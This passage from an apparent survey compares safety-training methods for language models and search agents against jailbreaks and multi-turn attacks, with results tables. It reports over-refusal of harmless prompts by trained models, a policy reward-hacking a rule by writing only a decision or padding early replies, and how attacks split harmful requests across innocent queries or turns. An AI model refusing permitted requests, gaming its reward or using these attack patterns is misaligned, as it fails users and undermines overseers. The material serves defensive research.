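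*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) seems to contradict the finding on over-refusal. In that paper's tests on benign tasks, STAIR refused 5.9% of the time with Llama and 6.3% with Qwen, the lowest rates of any defence in the comparison. Both results can be right if the benign tasks were ordinary requests that do not sound dangerous. STAIR's helpfulness prompts came from a general collection, and GPT-4o had confirmed that its safety prompts were harmful. The training data therefore included few requests that sound harmful but are not, and the policy may have learned to refuse requests because they sound harmful.

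Zhang and colleagues' own results may show signs of over-refusal. On InfoFlow, a test of judgement about privacy, the Llama model's score fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round alone. Both stayed above the untrained models. Zhang and colleagues attributed a rival method's score of 0.05 on the same test to refusals of harmless questions about privacy, and a milder form of the same problem could explain the drop in STAIR. In a 2025 talk, Yinpeng Dong, who co-wrote STAIR, acknowledged that RealSafe-R1, a later set of models based on the same approach, over-refuses in some conversations.

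### How COMPASS finds and corrects risky actions

An agent with a search engine can be less safe than the model it is built on. Across three sets of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses an average of 45.9% of the time without search and 52.1% as a search agent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 19.1% to 27.3%. This is partly because an agent can split a harmful request into queries that each look innocent. When Shen and colleagues added a 120-billion-parameter model to the Qwen agent to block unsafe queries, the rate of harmful responses fell only to 43.5%.

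In COMPASS, each node is a point in the agent's work, and each branch is an action: writing a query, extracting evidence from the results, or giving the final answer. The search looks for sequences of actions that end in harm. Ordinary MCTS would need many rollouts to estimate each action's risk, so COMPASS uses another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to estimate the risk of unfinished work, and these estimates guide selection. Some sequences still continue to a final answer, which a model scores for harm. Each tree gets 48 simulations and allows up to six steps.

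If a sequence ends in a response with a harm score of at least 0.7, the software looks for the first step whose average harm score is also at least 0.7. It selects that step, the next one and the final answer for correction. In sequences that end harmlessly, it selects the first action that DeepSeek-V3.2 rated at 0.7 or more, on the view that the action was dangerous even though it caused no harm this time.

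This rule picks the step where the risk crosses a threshold, which may not be the step where it rises most. If one step raises the average harm score from 0.1 to 0.65 and the next raises it to 0.72, the rule picks the second, although the first caused most of the increase. Many trees may also start above the threshold, because the training requests came from WildTeaming, a collection of jailbreak prompts, and the untrained Qwen agent responded harmfully to 86.8% of the test prompts from that collection. In those trees, the rule would pick the agent's first action regardless of what it was.

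COMPASS has Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the agent, review the risky step and write a safer one of the same type, whereas STAIR would pair the risky step with a better sibling from the tree. In one example, a user wanted a statement that homeless people are lazy and do not deserve help, and the agent searched for common stereotypes about homelessness. The model replaced this query with one about the main causes of homelessness. DPO then trains the agent to prefer the safer step to the risky one in that context.

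This provides a correction even when all the branches are bad, which is an advantage with jailbreak prompts. But the replacement is never rolled out, so nobody checks that the agent would end safely after the new query. The agent in the example could still write the offensive statement after reading about causes.

### What COMPASS's search added

Shen and colleagues used 2,000 harmful requests and 8,000 ordinary questions. They also trained agents on data from two simpler methods of exploration, random sequences of actions and ordinary MCTS without the risk estimates. Both versions kept the written replacements and the same amount of step-level DPO. The table shows the share of harmful responses on the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), a general set of harmful requests, and on StrongREJECT and WildTeaming, followed by the average accuracy on three sets of factual questions.

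| Qwen2.5-7B agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | Average harmful rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.3% | 32.3% | 86.8% | 52.1% | 28.4% |
| Random sequences | 20.5% | 21.7% | 42.2% | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| Ordinary MCTS | 15.1% | 15.3% | 33.4% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| COMPASS | 14.1% | 16.6% | 23.2% | 18.0% | 35.3% |

STAIR lacks this comparison, which favours search. However, random sequences alone produced 24 of the 34 points by which COMPASS lowered the average harmful rate. Ordinary MCTS removed another 7 points and the risk estimates about 3. Most of the benefit therefore came from the replacements and the training, much as most of STAIR's came from its warm-up.

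Nearly all the benefit of the estimates was on WildTeaming, the source of the training requests. COMPASS beat ordinary MCTS on RRB by one percentage point, or about 9 responses out of 919, while ordinary MCTS did better on StrongREJECT by about 4 responses out of 313. Both gaps are too small to mean much. More training data also helped more on WildTeaming than on StrongREJECT. Going from 500 harmful requests to 2,000 cut the harmful rate from 45.2% to 23.2% on WildTeaming, but only from 19.8% to 16.6% on StrongREJECT. The estimates may mainly help the agent with the kinds of jailbreak it trained on.

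Building the trees for COMPASS took 15.7 GPU hours, compared with 23.8 for ordinary MCTS, although these figures may not include the calls to DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger than the agent. Training COMPASS took 22 GPU hours in all. SafeSearch, an earlier method that rewards safe final answers and penalises unsafe queries, took 175 hours and reached an average harmful rate of 20.0%.

Correcting individual steps seems to matter more for agents than it did for STAIR. When Shen and colleagues used DPO only on final answers, the average harmful rate was 26.3%, compared with 18.0% for the full method. An agent fetches new text at each step, so an early mistake can affect everything it reads afterwards. The trained agent also searched less, averaging 2.6 steps on RRB compared with 5.0 for the untrained agent.

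Training the agent only to imitate the safer replacements produced the least harm, 12.7% on average, but its accuracy on factual questions fell to 25.5%, below the untrained agent's. DPO's advantage here is that it kept the agent useful, although it allowed more harm.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on corrections to Qwen's mistakes also reduced its average harmful rate from 27.3% to 14.6%. On StrongREJECT, the helpfulness of its safe responses rose from 1.29 to 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 is a bare refusal. The tests leave open whether the training causes over-refusal, because their harmless questions were trivia that no agent would have a reason to refuse.

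### What each method treats as ground truth

STAIR uses the policy's own rating of its final answer as the ground truth. A single rating can be noisy, and many steps get their value from only one rollout, so some sibling pairs may meet the required gap in value by chance. More rounds might also reinforce any systematic errors in how the policy rates harm, since each round's policy rates its own answers.

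COMPASS judges harm with DeepSeek-V3.2, a different model from the agent, so the two are less likely to miss the same harms. It also relies on DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for unfinished sequences, somewhat as PRISM relies on GPT-4o's score for each reasoning step. To check these scores, Shen and colleagues had five graduate-level AI safety researchers rate 48 unfinished sequences. The researchers and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed 85% of the time on whether a sequence was high-risk. The researchers rated as high-risk all the sequences that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 9 or 10 out of 10, but only 70% of those it scored 7 or 8.

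The method's threshold for correction is 7 out of 10, so false alarms will be most common among steps that barely meet it. Each false alarm trains the agent to avoid a step that people considered acceptable. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but leave more real mistakes uncorrected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as in the table, COMPASS's average harmful rate was 18.0%. This is probably too low, since the rate rose to 24.9% with Qwen3-Max as the judge and 27.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both of these judges still rated COMPASS safer than SafeSearch and much safer than the untrained agent, which had a harmful rate of 59.3% under Qwen3-Max and 61.4% under Claude Sonnet 4.5.

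Both teams trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues give limited hardware as the reason. A larger policy would probably detect more harm in its own answers, which would help STAIR. But it would also fail less often before this training, so the same search budget would find fewer mistakes to train on.

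## Training refusal across the turns of a conversation

STAIR and COMPASS start from a single request. In a conversation, a user can spread a harmful request over several messages, and a model that would refuse the request in one message may still answer the last message. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of such conversations. The model's final replies were safe 60% of the time on average, and only 38% of the time on the set written by people.

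### Why refusing the direct request is not enough

Most safety training pairs a single prompt with a good response and a bad one, which teaches the model to recognise harm that is visible in the prompt. Later in a conversation, a message may look harmless on its own but be harmful given what came before it, including the model's own replies. Single-prompt training data contains no such histories. Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure for Multi-Turn Safety* that two policies can have the same loss on single prompts while one fails at every turn of a conversation and the other never fails.

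Small risks also add up. If the chance of a first failure is at least $p$ at every turn, the chance of at least one failure in $T$ turns is at least

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

With a 5% risk per turn, that is 34% over eight turns.

Ma and colleagues point to another cause, shallow safety training, which mostly changes the first few words of a reply by teaching the model to open with a refusal. After several friendly exchanges, the natural opening is helpful, and a reply that begins that way continues much as it would have without safety training.

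The model may still represent the harm internally. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, examined the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The activations separated harmful conversations from harmless ones more clearly as the turns accumulated. But the pattern that marked harm was only weakly related to the pattern that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which the study used as a proxy for refusal. The study did not test causes, but it suggests that the model often has the information it needs and that training has to connect this information to the decision to refuse.

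Training on single prompts can still help against multi-turn attacks. Across five models and seven kinds of attack, the method from Fengpeng Li and colleagues reduced the average success rate to 29%, compared with 53% for previous methods, without using any conversations as training data. The remaining successful attacks leave room for training on conversations to improve refusal further.

### Correcting the turns that a search finds risky

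MUSE-D, the defensive half of the method in *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), gets its training data from an MCTS in which a simulated adversary chooses the user's messages and the policy replies. GPT-4o rates the safety of the policy's answers from 1 to 10, and a rating below 5 counts as a success for the adversary. A node's value is the share of its rollouts that the adversary won, so high values mark the policy's weak points.

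The preference pairs come from the harmful answers in the tree that ended successful attacks and from the policy's replies at earlier turns with a high value. The policy writes a safer version of each reply, and DPO trains it to prefer that version. An early reply can therefore count as a mistake even if it contained nothing harmful.

It is unclear how many early replies the method corrected. A turn qualifies if its value exceeds a threshold, which the paper gives as 5. But a turn's value is an average of rewards that are each 0 or 1, so it cannot exceed 1. Taken literally, the threshold would exclude every early turn.

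The rewriting step could also cause over-refusal. When the policy rewrites a reply, its instructions include the harmful question that the adversary was working towards, but in use it has only the messages so far. An innocent user might have written the same early messages. Yan and colleagues tested general abilities but not harmless conversations that begin like harmful ones. As in COMPASS, the method does not use rollouts to check whether the new reply would have improved the rest of the conversation.

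All the training dialogues came from attacks on Llama-3-8B. Yan and colleagues used them to train that model and two others, then compared the results with those of ordinary DPO. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | MUSE's own attack: before / DPO / MUSE-D | ActorAttack, another method: before / DPO / MUSE-D |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0% / 3.5% / 1.5% | 14.0% / 4.0% / 1.0% |
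| Llama-3-70B | 44.5% / 7.0% / 5.5% | 13.0% / 4.5% / 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5% / 54.5% / 47.5% | 57.0% / 38.5% / 14.5% |

On the Llama models, ordinary DPO achieved almost all of the reduction, and MUSE-D's further gains of 0.5 to 3 points are small given that the judge agreed with people on 89% of responses. The 24-point gain on Qwen against ActorAttack is much more convincing, but MUSE's own attack still succeeded against Qwen almost half the time. Qwen was trained on another model's mistakes, and STAIR's results suggest that building new trees with Qwen itself would have helped.

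### Scoring a reply by how the conversation ends

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, use rollouts to score the replies themselves. At a given turn, the policy has two candidate replies, $r$ and $r'$. It continues the conversation from each one to the end, against a simulated adversary, and a reward model scores each ending for both safety and helpfulness. If the scores are $R$ and $R'$, training minimises

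$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\big[\log \rho(r)-\log \rho(r')\big]-\big[R-R'\big]\right)^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the same ratio as in DPO, measured against the policy before the update, and the constant $\eta$ controls how far the policy can move.

DPO uses only which reply was better, whereas this loss also uses how much better it was. With $\eta = 1$ and scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss reaches zero when the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's is $e^{0.6} \approx 1.8$ times what it was before. If both conversations end equally well, the target is zero, and the loss is smallest when this ratio stays the same.

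Each reply gets only one rollout, so the scores are noisy. Guo and colleagues also build their pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring continuations, which exaggerates the difference in score within each pair.

Training alternates between the policy and the adversary for three rounds, so the adversary keeps searching for the policy's remaining weaknesses. Each round uses 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, with conversations of up to five turns. In the first round, the policy is still too unsafe to produce many good candidates, so it rewrites its harmful replies using a safety prompt.

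The third-round adversary's attack success rate on Zephyr-7B fell from 74.5% before training to 42.5%, 30.5% and 23.5% after the first, second and third rounds. On Llama-2-7B it fell from 50.5% to 24.0%. The best rival method left the rate at 48.5% on Zephyr and 36.5% on Llama. This test favours MTSA, which trained its models against earlier versions of the same adversary. But two attack methods not used in training also became much less successful on Zephyr, falling from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Zephyr's score for general conversation hardly changed.

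The evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. In the paper's main table, Zephyr's rate of wrong refusals on XSTest falls from 0.283 to 0.231, but the text reports an increase of 5.62%. The extra rollouts add fairly little compute. The method processes 2,158 tokens, 20% more than the 1,792 needed to train on only the last reply.

### Weighting the turns where the model is inconsistent

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAD-Align, which trains models on conversations that include images. Three models, acting as planner, attacker and responder, generated 11,270 dialogues with an average of four turns, and training used 7,000 of them. The policy first learns to refuse from about 500 single-turn examples, then trains on the dialogues using GRPO with eight rollouts per dialogue.

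A larger model scores every turn for safety and helpfulness. The method gives more weight to turns where the safety scores vary across the eight rollouts, since the policy's behaviour there is inconsistent. If $V_t$ is the variance of the safety scores at turn $t$ and $m_t$ is their mean, the weight of the turn is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}, \qquad U_t = V_t\,e^{-m_t}$$

The reward for a rollout is the weighted sum of its turns' scores, with helpfulness counting one tenth as much as safety.

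These weights can be nearly equal. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible $U_t$ is about 0.16, so in a four-turn dialogue the most contested turn would get at most 28% of the weight, leaving 24% for each of the others. A wider scale allows larger differences between the weights.

Turns at which all eight rollouts are equally unsafe get the lowest weight, the same as turns at which all eight are safe. Zhu and colleagues write that the exponential term handles this case, but that term is multiplied by the variance, which is zero here. The error does little harm by itself, because equal scores give GRPO no signal anyway. For the same reason, this stage can't correct a mistake the policy always makes, so the earlier refusal examples matter. Without them, the gains were modest, and the policy often answered even when it had recognised a harmful intention.

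On eight-turn dialogues, the full TAD-Align method reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.9% to 28.1%, compared with 30.9% for a rival method trained on 30,000 examples. TAD-Align also slightly reduced over-refusal in the other model tested, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from 8.5% to 7.5% on one set of harmless prompts and from 17.0% to 12.8% on another.

Zhu and colleagues also tried other turn weights on Qwen. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original.

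| Turn weights | Successful attacks | Preferred for helpfulness | Preferred for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 29.5% | 27.4% | 53.5% |
| Based on the least safe turn | 10.4% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| TAD-Align | 28.1% | 63.2% | 58.2% |

TAD-Align's weights made the model more helpful but hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. Basing the reward on the least safe turn reduced successful attacks far more. Under this rule, good replies can't make up for a harmful one, as they can when the reward is an average over turns. This simpler rule looks better for a developer whose main concern is harmful output.

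### A decision that a rule can check

MUSE-D, MTSA and TAD-Align all depend on a model's judgement of what the policy wrote, but one version of ShallowDefend, from Ma and colleagues, does not. At every turn, the policy writes a line about the user's intent, then a line with its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. The method puts an explicit decision near the start because the early part of an output tends to determine the rest.

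Ma and colleagues know the right decision for each training conversation in advance from its source. Half the conversations are based on harmful requests from a standard collection, and the other half are ordinary dialogues of similar form and length. The reward is 1 if the last decision is REFUSE in a harmful conversation or COMPLY in a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

This rule was still open to reward hacking. A policy could earn the reward by writing only the decision, so the rule also requires a reply. When the length limit applied only to the whole conversation, the policy wrote long replies to the easy early messages and ran out of space before the difficult last one, so Ma and colleagues limited each turn to 2,048 tokens.

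Training uses GRPO with flat groups of 16 rollouts instead of a tree. The groups are large because a reward of 0 or 1 often gives every rollout the same score. The user's messages come from a fixed script, and the policy writes its own replies for up to seven turns. Only the last output affects training.

A second version uses a safety classifier as the judge. The classifier scores the final reply 1 if it is safe or, in a harmless conversation, if it helps. This version adds a third decision, SAFE-REDIRECT, for replies that steer the user towards something harmless. The rule can't use this option because REFUSE and SAFE-REDIRECT can both be right for the same harmful request.

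### What the rule cannot see

The rule does not score the reply, so a policy that wrote REFUSE and then gave the harmful answer would get full reward. A real refusal earns the same reward, so the policy would gain nothing by doing this, but the reward would not correct it either.

Ma and colleagues checked how closely replies follow decisions by replacing the decision at the last turn of 104 harmful conversations and letting the model write only the reply. With REFUSE in place, even the untrained models always replied safely. With COMPLY in place, the untrained models became much less safe, while their trained versions remained far safer. The decision therefore controls the reply, and training also made the replies safer. This is good evidence for these models after this amount of training, but a trainer who continued longer would still need to check samples of the replies.

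The rule also requires every conversation to have one correct label. In the email example, the account's real owner and a thief might send the same messages. The correct label would be COMPLY or REFUSE depending on which request the dialogue came from, but the policy cannot distinguish the two cases. Reasonable people also disagree about some requests, and others deserve a partial answer. Known labels are therefore least useful for the borderline requests that matter most to tree search.

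### Comparing the methods on the same dialogues

Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with several methods on the same dialogues. The table shows the average share of safe final replies across the five sets of harmful conversations, and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused. X-Boundary trains a model's internal activations to separate harmful from harmless content.

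| Training | Safe, Llama | Safe, Qwen | Over-refusal, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 46.1% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 80.2% | 10.4% | 26.0% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 84.8% | 10.8% | 38.4% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 85.7% | 8.4% | 20.4% |
| X-Boundary | 86.3% | 64.6% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| ShallowDefend, rule | 90.4% | 93.4% | 20.4% | 26.4% |
| ShallowDefend, judge | 92.9% | 87.6% | 21.6% | 16.8% |

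This table compares training objectives using the same dialogues. MUSE-D trained without the dialogues its tree search would have found, and MTSA trained without an adversary that learns alongside the policy, so the comparison doesn't test whether either component helps. On Llama, neither method's objective had an advantage over ordinary DPO.

The results on Llama probably understate what the older methods can do. With their published settings, DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary barely changed Qwen, so Ma and colleagues found better settings for each. DPO, for instance, needed a higher learning rate and eight passes through the data. Ma and colleagues kept the published settings for Llama, where DPO gained only 9.5 points over the untrained model, so more tuning might have helped there too. On Qwen, which is the fairer test, the rule reward's lead of 7.7 points over MUSE-D is well outside the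 margins of error. The judge reward's lead of 1.9 points is not clear, and Ma and colleagues treat the judge reward and MUSE-D as comparable.

Part of the improvement comes from the decision format. Instructing the models to use the rule version's format, without any training, raised the safe rate to 66.3% on Llama and 71.8% on Qwen. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line and trained Llama with the judge reward, safety fell on every test set and, on the human-written conversations, was worse than with no defence. Removing the line about intent did much less damage and mainly made the decisions less precise.

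The training also increased over-refusal. With the rule reward, Llama refused 20.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 10.0%, and on a second set of harmless prompts the rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4%. Half of the training conversations were harmless, but this did not prevent the increase. They were ordinary dialogues and probably included few harmless requests that sound dangerous. STAIR may have had the same problem. Adding more of the same harmless dialogues reduced over-refusal only slightly.

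### Rewarding every turn or only the last

Ma and colleagues also tried spreading the final reward over every turn. Safety fell, and over-refusal dropped to the lowest level of any variant they tested. They explain that most turns are easy and call for compliance, so rewarding all of them pushes the policy towards complying.

This experiment is a good reason not to copy a final reward onto every turn, but it provides little evidence about training early replies against a user who responds to them. It therefore may not contradict MUSE-D and MTSA, which both train earlier replies. Copying the reward credits each turn whether or not it affected the outcome, a problem that comparing sibling replies avoids. The user's messages also follow a fixed script whatever the policy writes, so early replies have little chance to change where the conversation goes.

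### Judges and scripted users

Training with the rule needs no judge, but testing still does, and the safe rates in the table come from GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini and five other judges agreed only moderately on 3,738 conversations. On one test set, the rule-trained Qwen model's safe rate was 99.3% with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 74.0% with another judge. The ranking of the methods was more stable. Across the 25 combinations of the five other judges and five test sets, the rule-trained Qwen model always ranked first or second, and it was strictly best in 22. The judge-trained version ranked below second in nine. The rule reward's lead therefore doesn't depend on one judge's preferences, although the exact safe rates do.

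All the attacks were scripted, in both training and testing. The human-written conversations were also replayed, so nobody adapted to the new model's replies. A real adversary could look for messages that lead the policy to write COMPLY, as MTSA's adversary would. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this as an open problem.

The rule could also mislabel conversations if it were moved into a tree with an adaptive user. In a script, the last message always carries the harmful request, so the label fits. If the user responds to the policy, some branches of a harmful conversation may end with the user giving up or asking something innocent. COMPLY would then be the right decision, but the label would still be REFUSE, which would teach the policy to over-refuse. Someone would have to check the label at the end of each branch, so training would again depend on a fallible judge.

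## Testing whether the tree search was worth its cost

ShallowDefend trained on flat groups of complete conversations and still produced the safest models in its comparison, so safe results after tree search do not prove that the tree was necessary. To test whether it was, a trainer has to train a second policy with the same budget but no tree, then compare the two policies.

### What an equal-cost test holds fixed

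The trainer should compare a policy trained on trees with one trained on independent samples, where the policy writes complete answers separately and the judge scores each one. Both policies should start from the same warmed-up model and train with the same prompts, judge, reward formula and number of rounds. With independent sampling, the best and worst answers to a prompt form a preference pair for DPO, and the separate answers form the group for GRPO. The trainer then tests both policies on new prompts, using a judge not used in training.

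The warm-up has to be the same because it can account for much of the improvement, as it did in STAIR. In a similar comparison in COMPASS, random sequences of actions produced most of the benefit.

The compute budget has to include the judge's work. The three-turn tree with two branches at each turn has 14 turns and 8 endings. If one judge call uses as much compute as writing $j$ turns, the tree uses the compute of $14 + 8j$ turns when the judge scores only the endings and $14 + 14j$ when it scores every turn. A separate three-turn dialogue, scored once, uses $3 + j$. The table shows how many separate dialogues the trainer could generate and score with the same compute as the tree.

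| Cost of one judge call | Judge scores only the endings | Judge scores every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 turn | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 turns | 6.3 | 9.3 |

If judging is free, the tree produces its 8 endings for less than separate sampling would. But if the judge scores every turn and each call costs more than generating about 1.7 turns, separate sampling produces more endings for the same money, and those endings are independent. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict, as STAIR's does, could easily cost more than that when the turns are short.

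The test also needs about 900 prompts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-response rates of 20% and 15%, and StrongREJECT has 313. Each kind of training should be run several times too, because Agarwal and colleagues' repeated runs of one method differed by more than most of the gaps between methods.

### Best-of-N against search at the same compute

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, compared searches for safe answers at equal compute. They searched while the model was answering, not during training, so their results bear on how much compute searching takes but not on what a policy learns from a tree. The policy was Llama 3 8B, and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored both finished and unfinished answers. They measured compute in trillions of floating-point operations (TFLOP).

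At about 90 TFLOP, attacks succeeded roughly 50% of the time against Best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against MCTS. These figures come from a tenth of one test set. The published rates for that subset are multiples of 1/32, which suggests it has 32 prompts. The gap between Best-of-N and beam search would then be six or seven answers, which could be chance.

Larger tests gave the same ranking. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on two full sets of harmful requests, with every method allowed as much compute as Best-of-N with 32 answers.

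| Method | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| MCTS | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Ai2 Refusals has 200 prompts, so Best-of-N stopped 26 more attacks than beam search did. That is unlikely to be luck.

The experiments used only one type of jailbreak and answers of at most 32 tokens, or about two sentences. A harmful answer that begins with a polite preamble might be cut off before the harmful part. Search should also help most when an early mistake can do damage later in the answer, and short answers leave little room for that. The paper names no separate judge of whether attacks succeeded. If Llama Guard did that too, the results show which method scored best with Llama Guard, and a wider search could have gained by finding answers that it misjudged.

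### Why repeated judge calls were expensive

Qiu, Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of beam search and MCTS to repeated judge calls. At each step, the search makes $K$ calls to choose among $K$ continuations, while Best-of-N needs one call per finished answer. Llama Guard has about an eighth as many parameters as the policy, so roughly eight Llama Guard calls take as much compute as one policy pass over the same text.

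In beam search, raising the number of continuations per node from two to four reduced the attack success rate from 78% to 56%, but increased compute from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Best-of-N lowered the rate to about 50% with 90 TFLOP. Extending the MCTS lookahead by two steps lowered the rate from 90.6% to 87.5%, a difference of one answer if there were 32 prompts.

Their remedy is a reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call. They started from Llama Guard and had the original version score the opening parts of conversations from an existing dataset, which produced 4 million scores. The new model then learned to predict each score one token early, by minimising

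$$\big(M(s)_a - R(sa)\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the token that came next in the dataset, $R(sa)$ is Llama Guard's score once that token is in place, and $M(s)_a$ is the new model's prediction. Each training example corrects the prediction for only one token, since scoring every alternative would have required the many calls that the method is meant to avoid. Tokens that never occur in the dataset therefore have unreliable predictions, and the search excludes them. It also considers only continuations that the policy finds fairly likely, and stores the computation for shared beginnings.

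A beam search guided by this model cut the attack success rate to about 40% using 60 TFLOP. The strongest alternative needed about 190 TFLOP to reach the same rate. Widening the search from 1 sequence to 64 reduced the attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 82.7% to 33.6%.

Most of the new reward model's predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's scores, on a scale from −10 to 10. It therefore guided the search with much less compute but no more accuracy, which supports the explanation based on judge calls. Misleading scores may also have contributed, since they made search fall behind repeated sampling in mathematics. The compute figures cover only answering, not training the new reward model, and a policy that divides text into different tokens needs its own version of that model.

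The overhead should be smaller in training methods that judge only finished answers, such as STAIR and MTSA. It is more of a concern for PRISM and COMPASS, which use a large model to score unfinished answers.

### Counting steps instead of compute

STAIR's results for search at inference time look more favourable. Zhang and colleagues guided the final policy with the process reward model they had trained on their trees. Best-of-N and beam search each raised goodness on StrongREJECT by about 0.06 and the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 3 points. Beam search raised average goodness from 0.88 to 0.94, which halved the remaining compliance with harmful requests.

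Zhang and colleagues measured compute differently, though, by counting the reasoning steps that the policy wrote, relative to writing one answer. By that measure, Best-of-N with eight answers uses as much compute as a beam search that keeps two partial answers and writes four continuations of each. The measure leaves out the reward model's compute, although the reward model is as large as the policy.

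For a four-step answer, both methods generate 32 steps. Best-of-N then has the reward model read eight complete answers, which is another 32 steps. Beam search has it read eight candidates after every step, which comes to $8 \times (1+2+3+4) = 80$ steps if the reward model rereads each candidate from the beginning. The total is then 112 steps for beam search and 64 for Best-of-N. Storing the earlier computation would remove most of the difference.

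STAIR and SAFFRON-1 therefore don't contradict each other. Even without counting the reward model's compute, beam search gained no more safety than Best-of-N. STAIR's result is good evidence that trees can produce a useful reward model as a by-product, but it isn't a reason to search step by step when ranking finished answers works as well.

### Whether a better guide would help

A tree search can beat Best-of-N on general tasks if it has a suitable score to guide it. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *TreeBoN* that when an ordinary reward model scored an unfinished answer highly, it did not reliably score the finished answer highly. This is probably because these models are trained on complete responses.

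During the search, their method replaces the reward model with a language model already trained by DPO. It scores each token using the ratio from DPO's loss, so a partial answer scores well if DPO made its tokens more likely. The search generates 128 openings, keeps the best 32, generates four continuations of each, and repeats this until the answers are complete. An ordinary reward model then selects the final answer. The method generates the same total amount of text as Best-of-N with 128 answers.

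On 100 prompts from each dataset, GPT-4 preferred the tree's answers to Best-of-N's about 60% to 65% of the time. With about a sixteenth of the compute, the tree still won 55% of comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from a tie on so few prompts. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) also runs MCTS while answering, guided by a weaker language model. Both evaluations tested general quality, not refusal.

Early scores might work better for refusal than for general quality, because a safe response often declines in its first few words. But a search that dropped branches after the first sentence would keep answers that refuse and then comply, like those from the policies trained against WildGuard. Anyone who uses early scores to guide a refusal tree should therefore compare them with verdicts on the finished answers, and count the guide's compute in the budget.

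### Testing for needless refusals

A model that refuses everything will win a comparison that measures only resistance to attacks. STAIR's refusal rate of 99% on the harmful half of XSTest, where Zhang and colleagues counted partial refusals as refusals, therefore doesn't measure over-refusal.

The wording of refusals in the training data can also affect the result, with or without tree search. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits refusals into a standard statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with responses, changing only the form of those responses. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

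| Form of the training refusals | Harmful requests answered | XSTest, harmless half, answered | OKTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and explanation | 2% and 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement only | 3% and 2% | 48% | 44% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and explanation | 2% and 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Varied statements and explanation | 2% and 2% | 55% | 55% |
| Explanation only | 2% and 6% | 71% | 60% |
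| Explanation that names the request | 4% and 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the standard statement greatly reduced over-refusal but slightly reduced safety, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Cutting each explanation to one sentence had little effect, so length does not explain the result. Even a fixed friendly opening was harmful, which suggests that the model learns to connect a repeated phrase with surface features of the prompt.

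Kim and Kim tested this by adding the statement only to responses to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "money", the model answered 36% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 60% after training on explanations alone. When the word was "shoot", it answered 72%, compared with 88%.

An equal-compute test should therefore use the same style of refusal for tree search and independent sampling. If the tree's refusals give specific reasons and the independently sampled ones begin with a stock apology, the policy trained on the tree's refusals may over-refuse less because of that difference in style rather than the search. The trainer should also check how varied the refusals are after each round. If the judge scores one opening phrase slightly higher, the tree could produce mostly refusals that begin with it, which could increase over-refusal.

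### Who decides that an answer is a refusal

Over-refusal tests also need a judge, and a judge that is good at detecting harm may be poor at detecting refusals. Kim and Kim gave the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B, two sets of instructions. The safety instructions were for judging whether a response complied with a harmful request. The refusal instructions had a stricter definition of an answer, under which a vague or evasive reply counted as a refusal. Kim and Kim compared the model's judgments under each set with human labels for 550 responses to harmless requests.

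| Who decides | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 58% | |
| Refusal instructions | 71% | 60% | 0.81 |
| WildGuard | 79% | 68% | 0.60 |
| Safety instructions | 81% | 75% | 0.48 |

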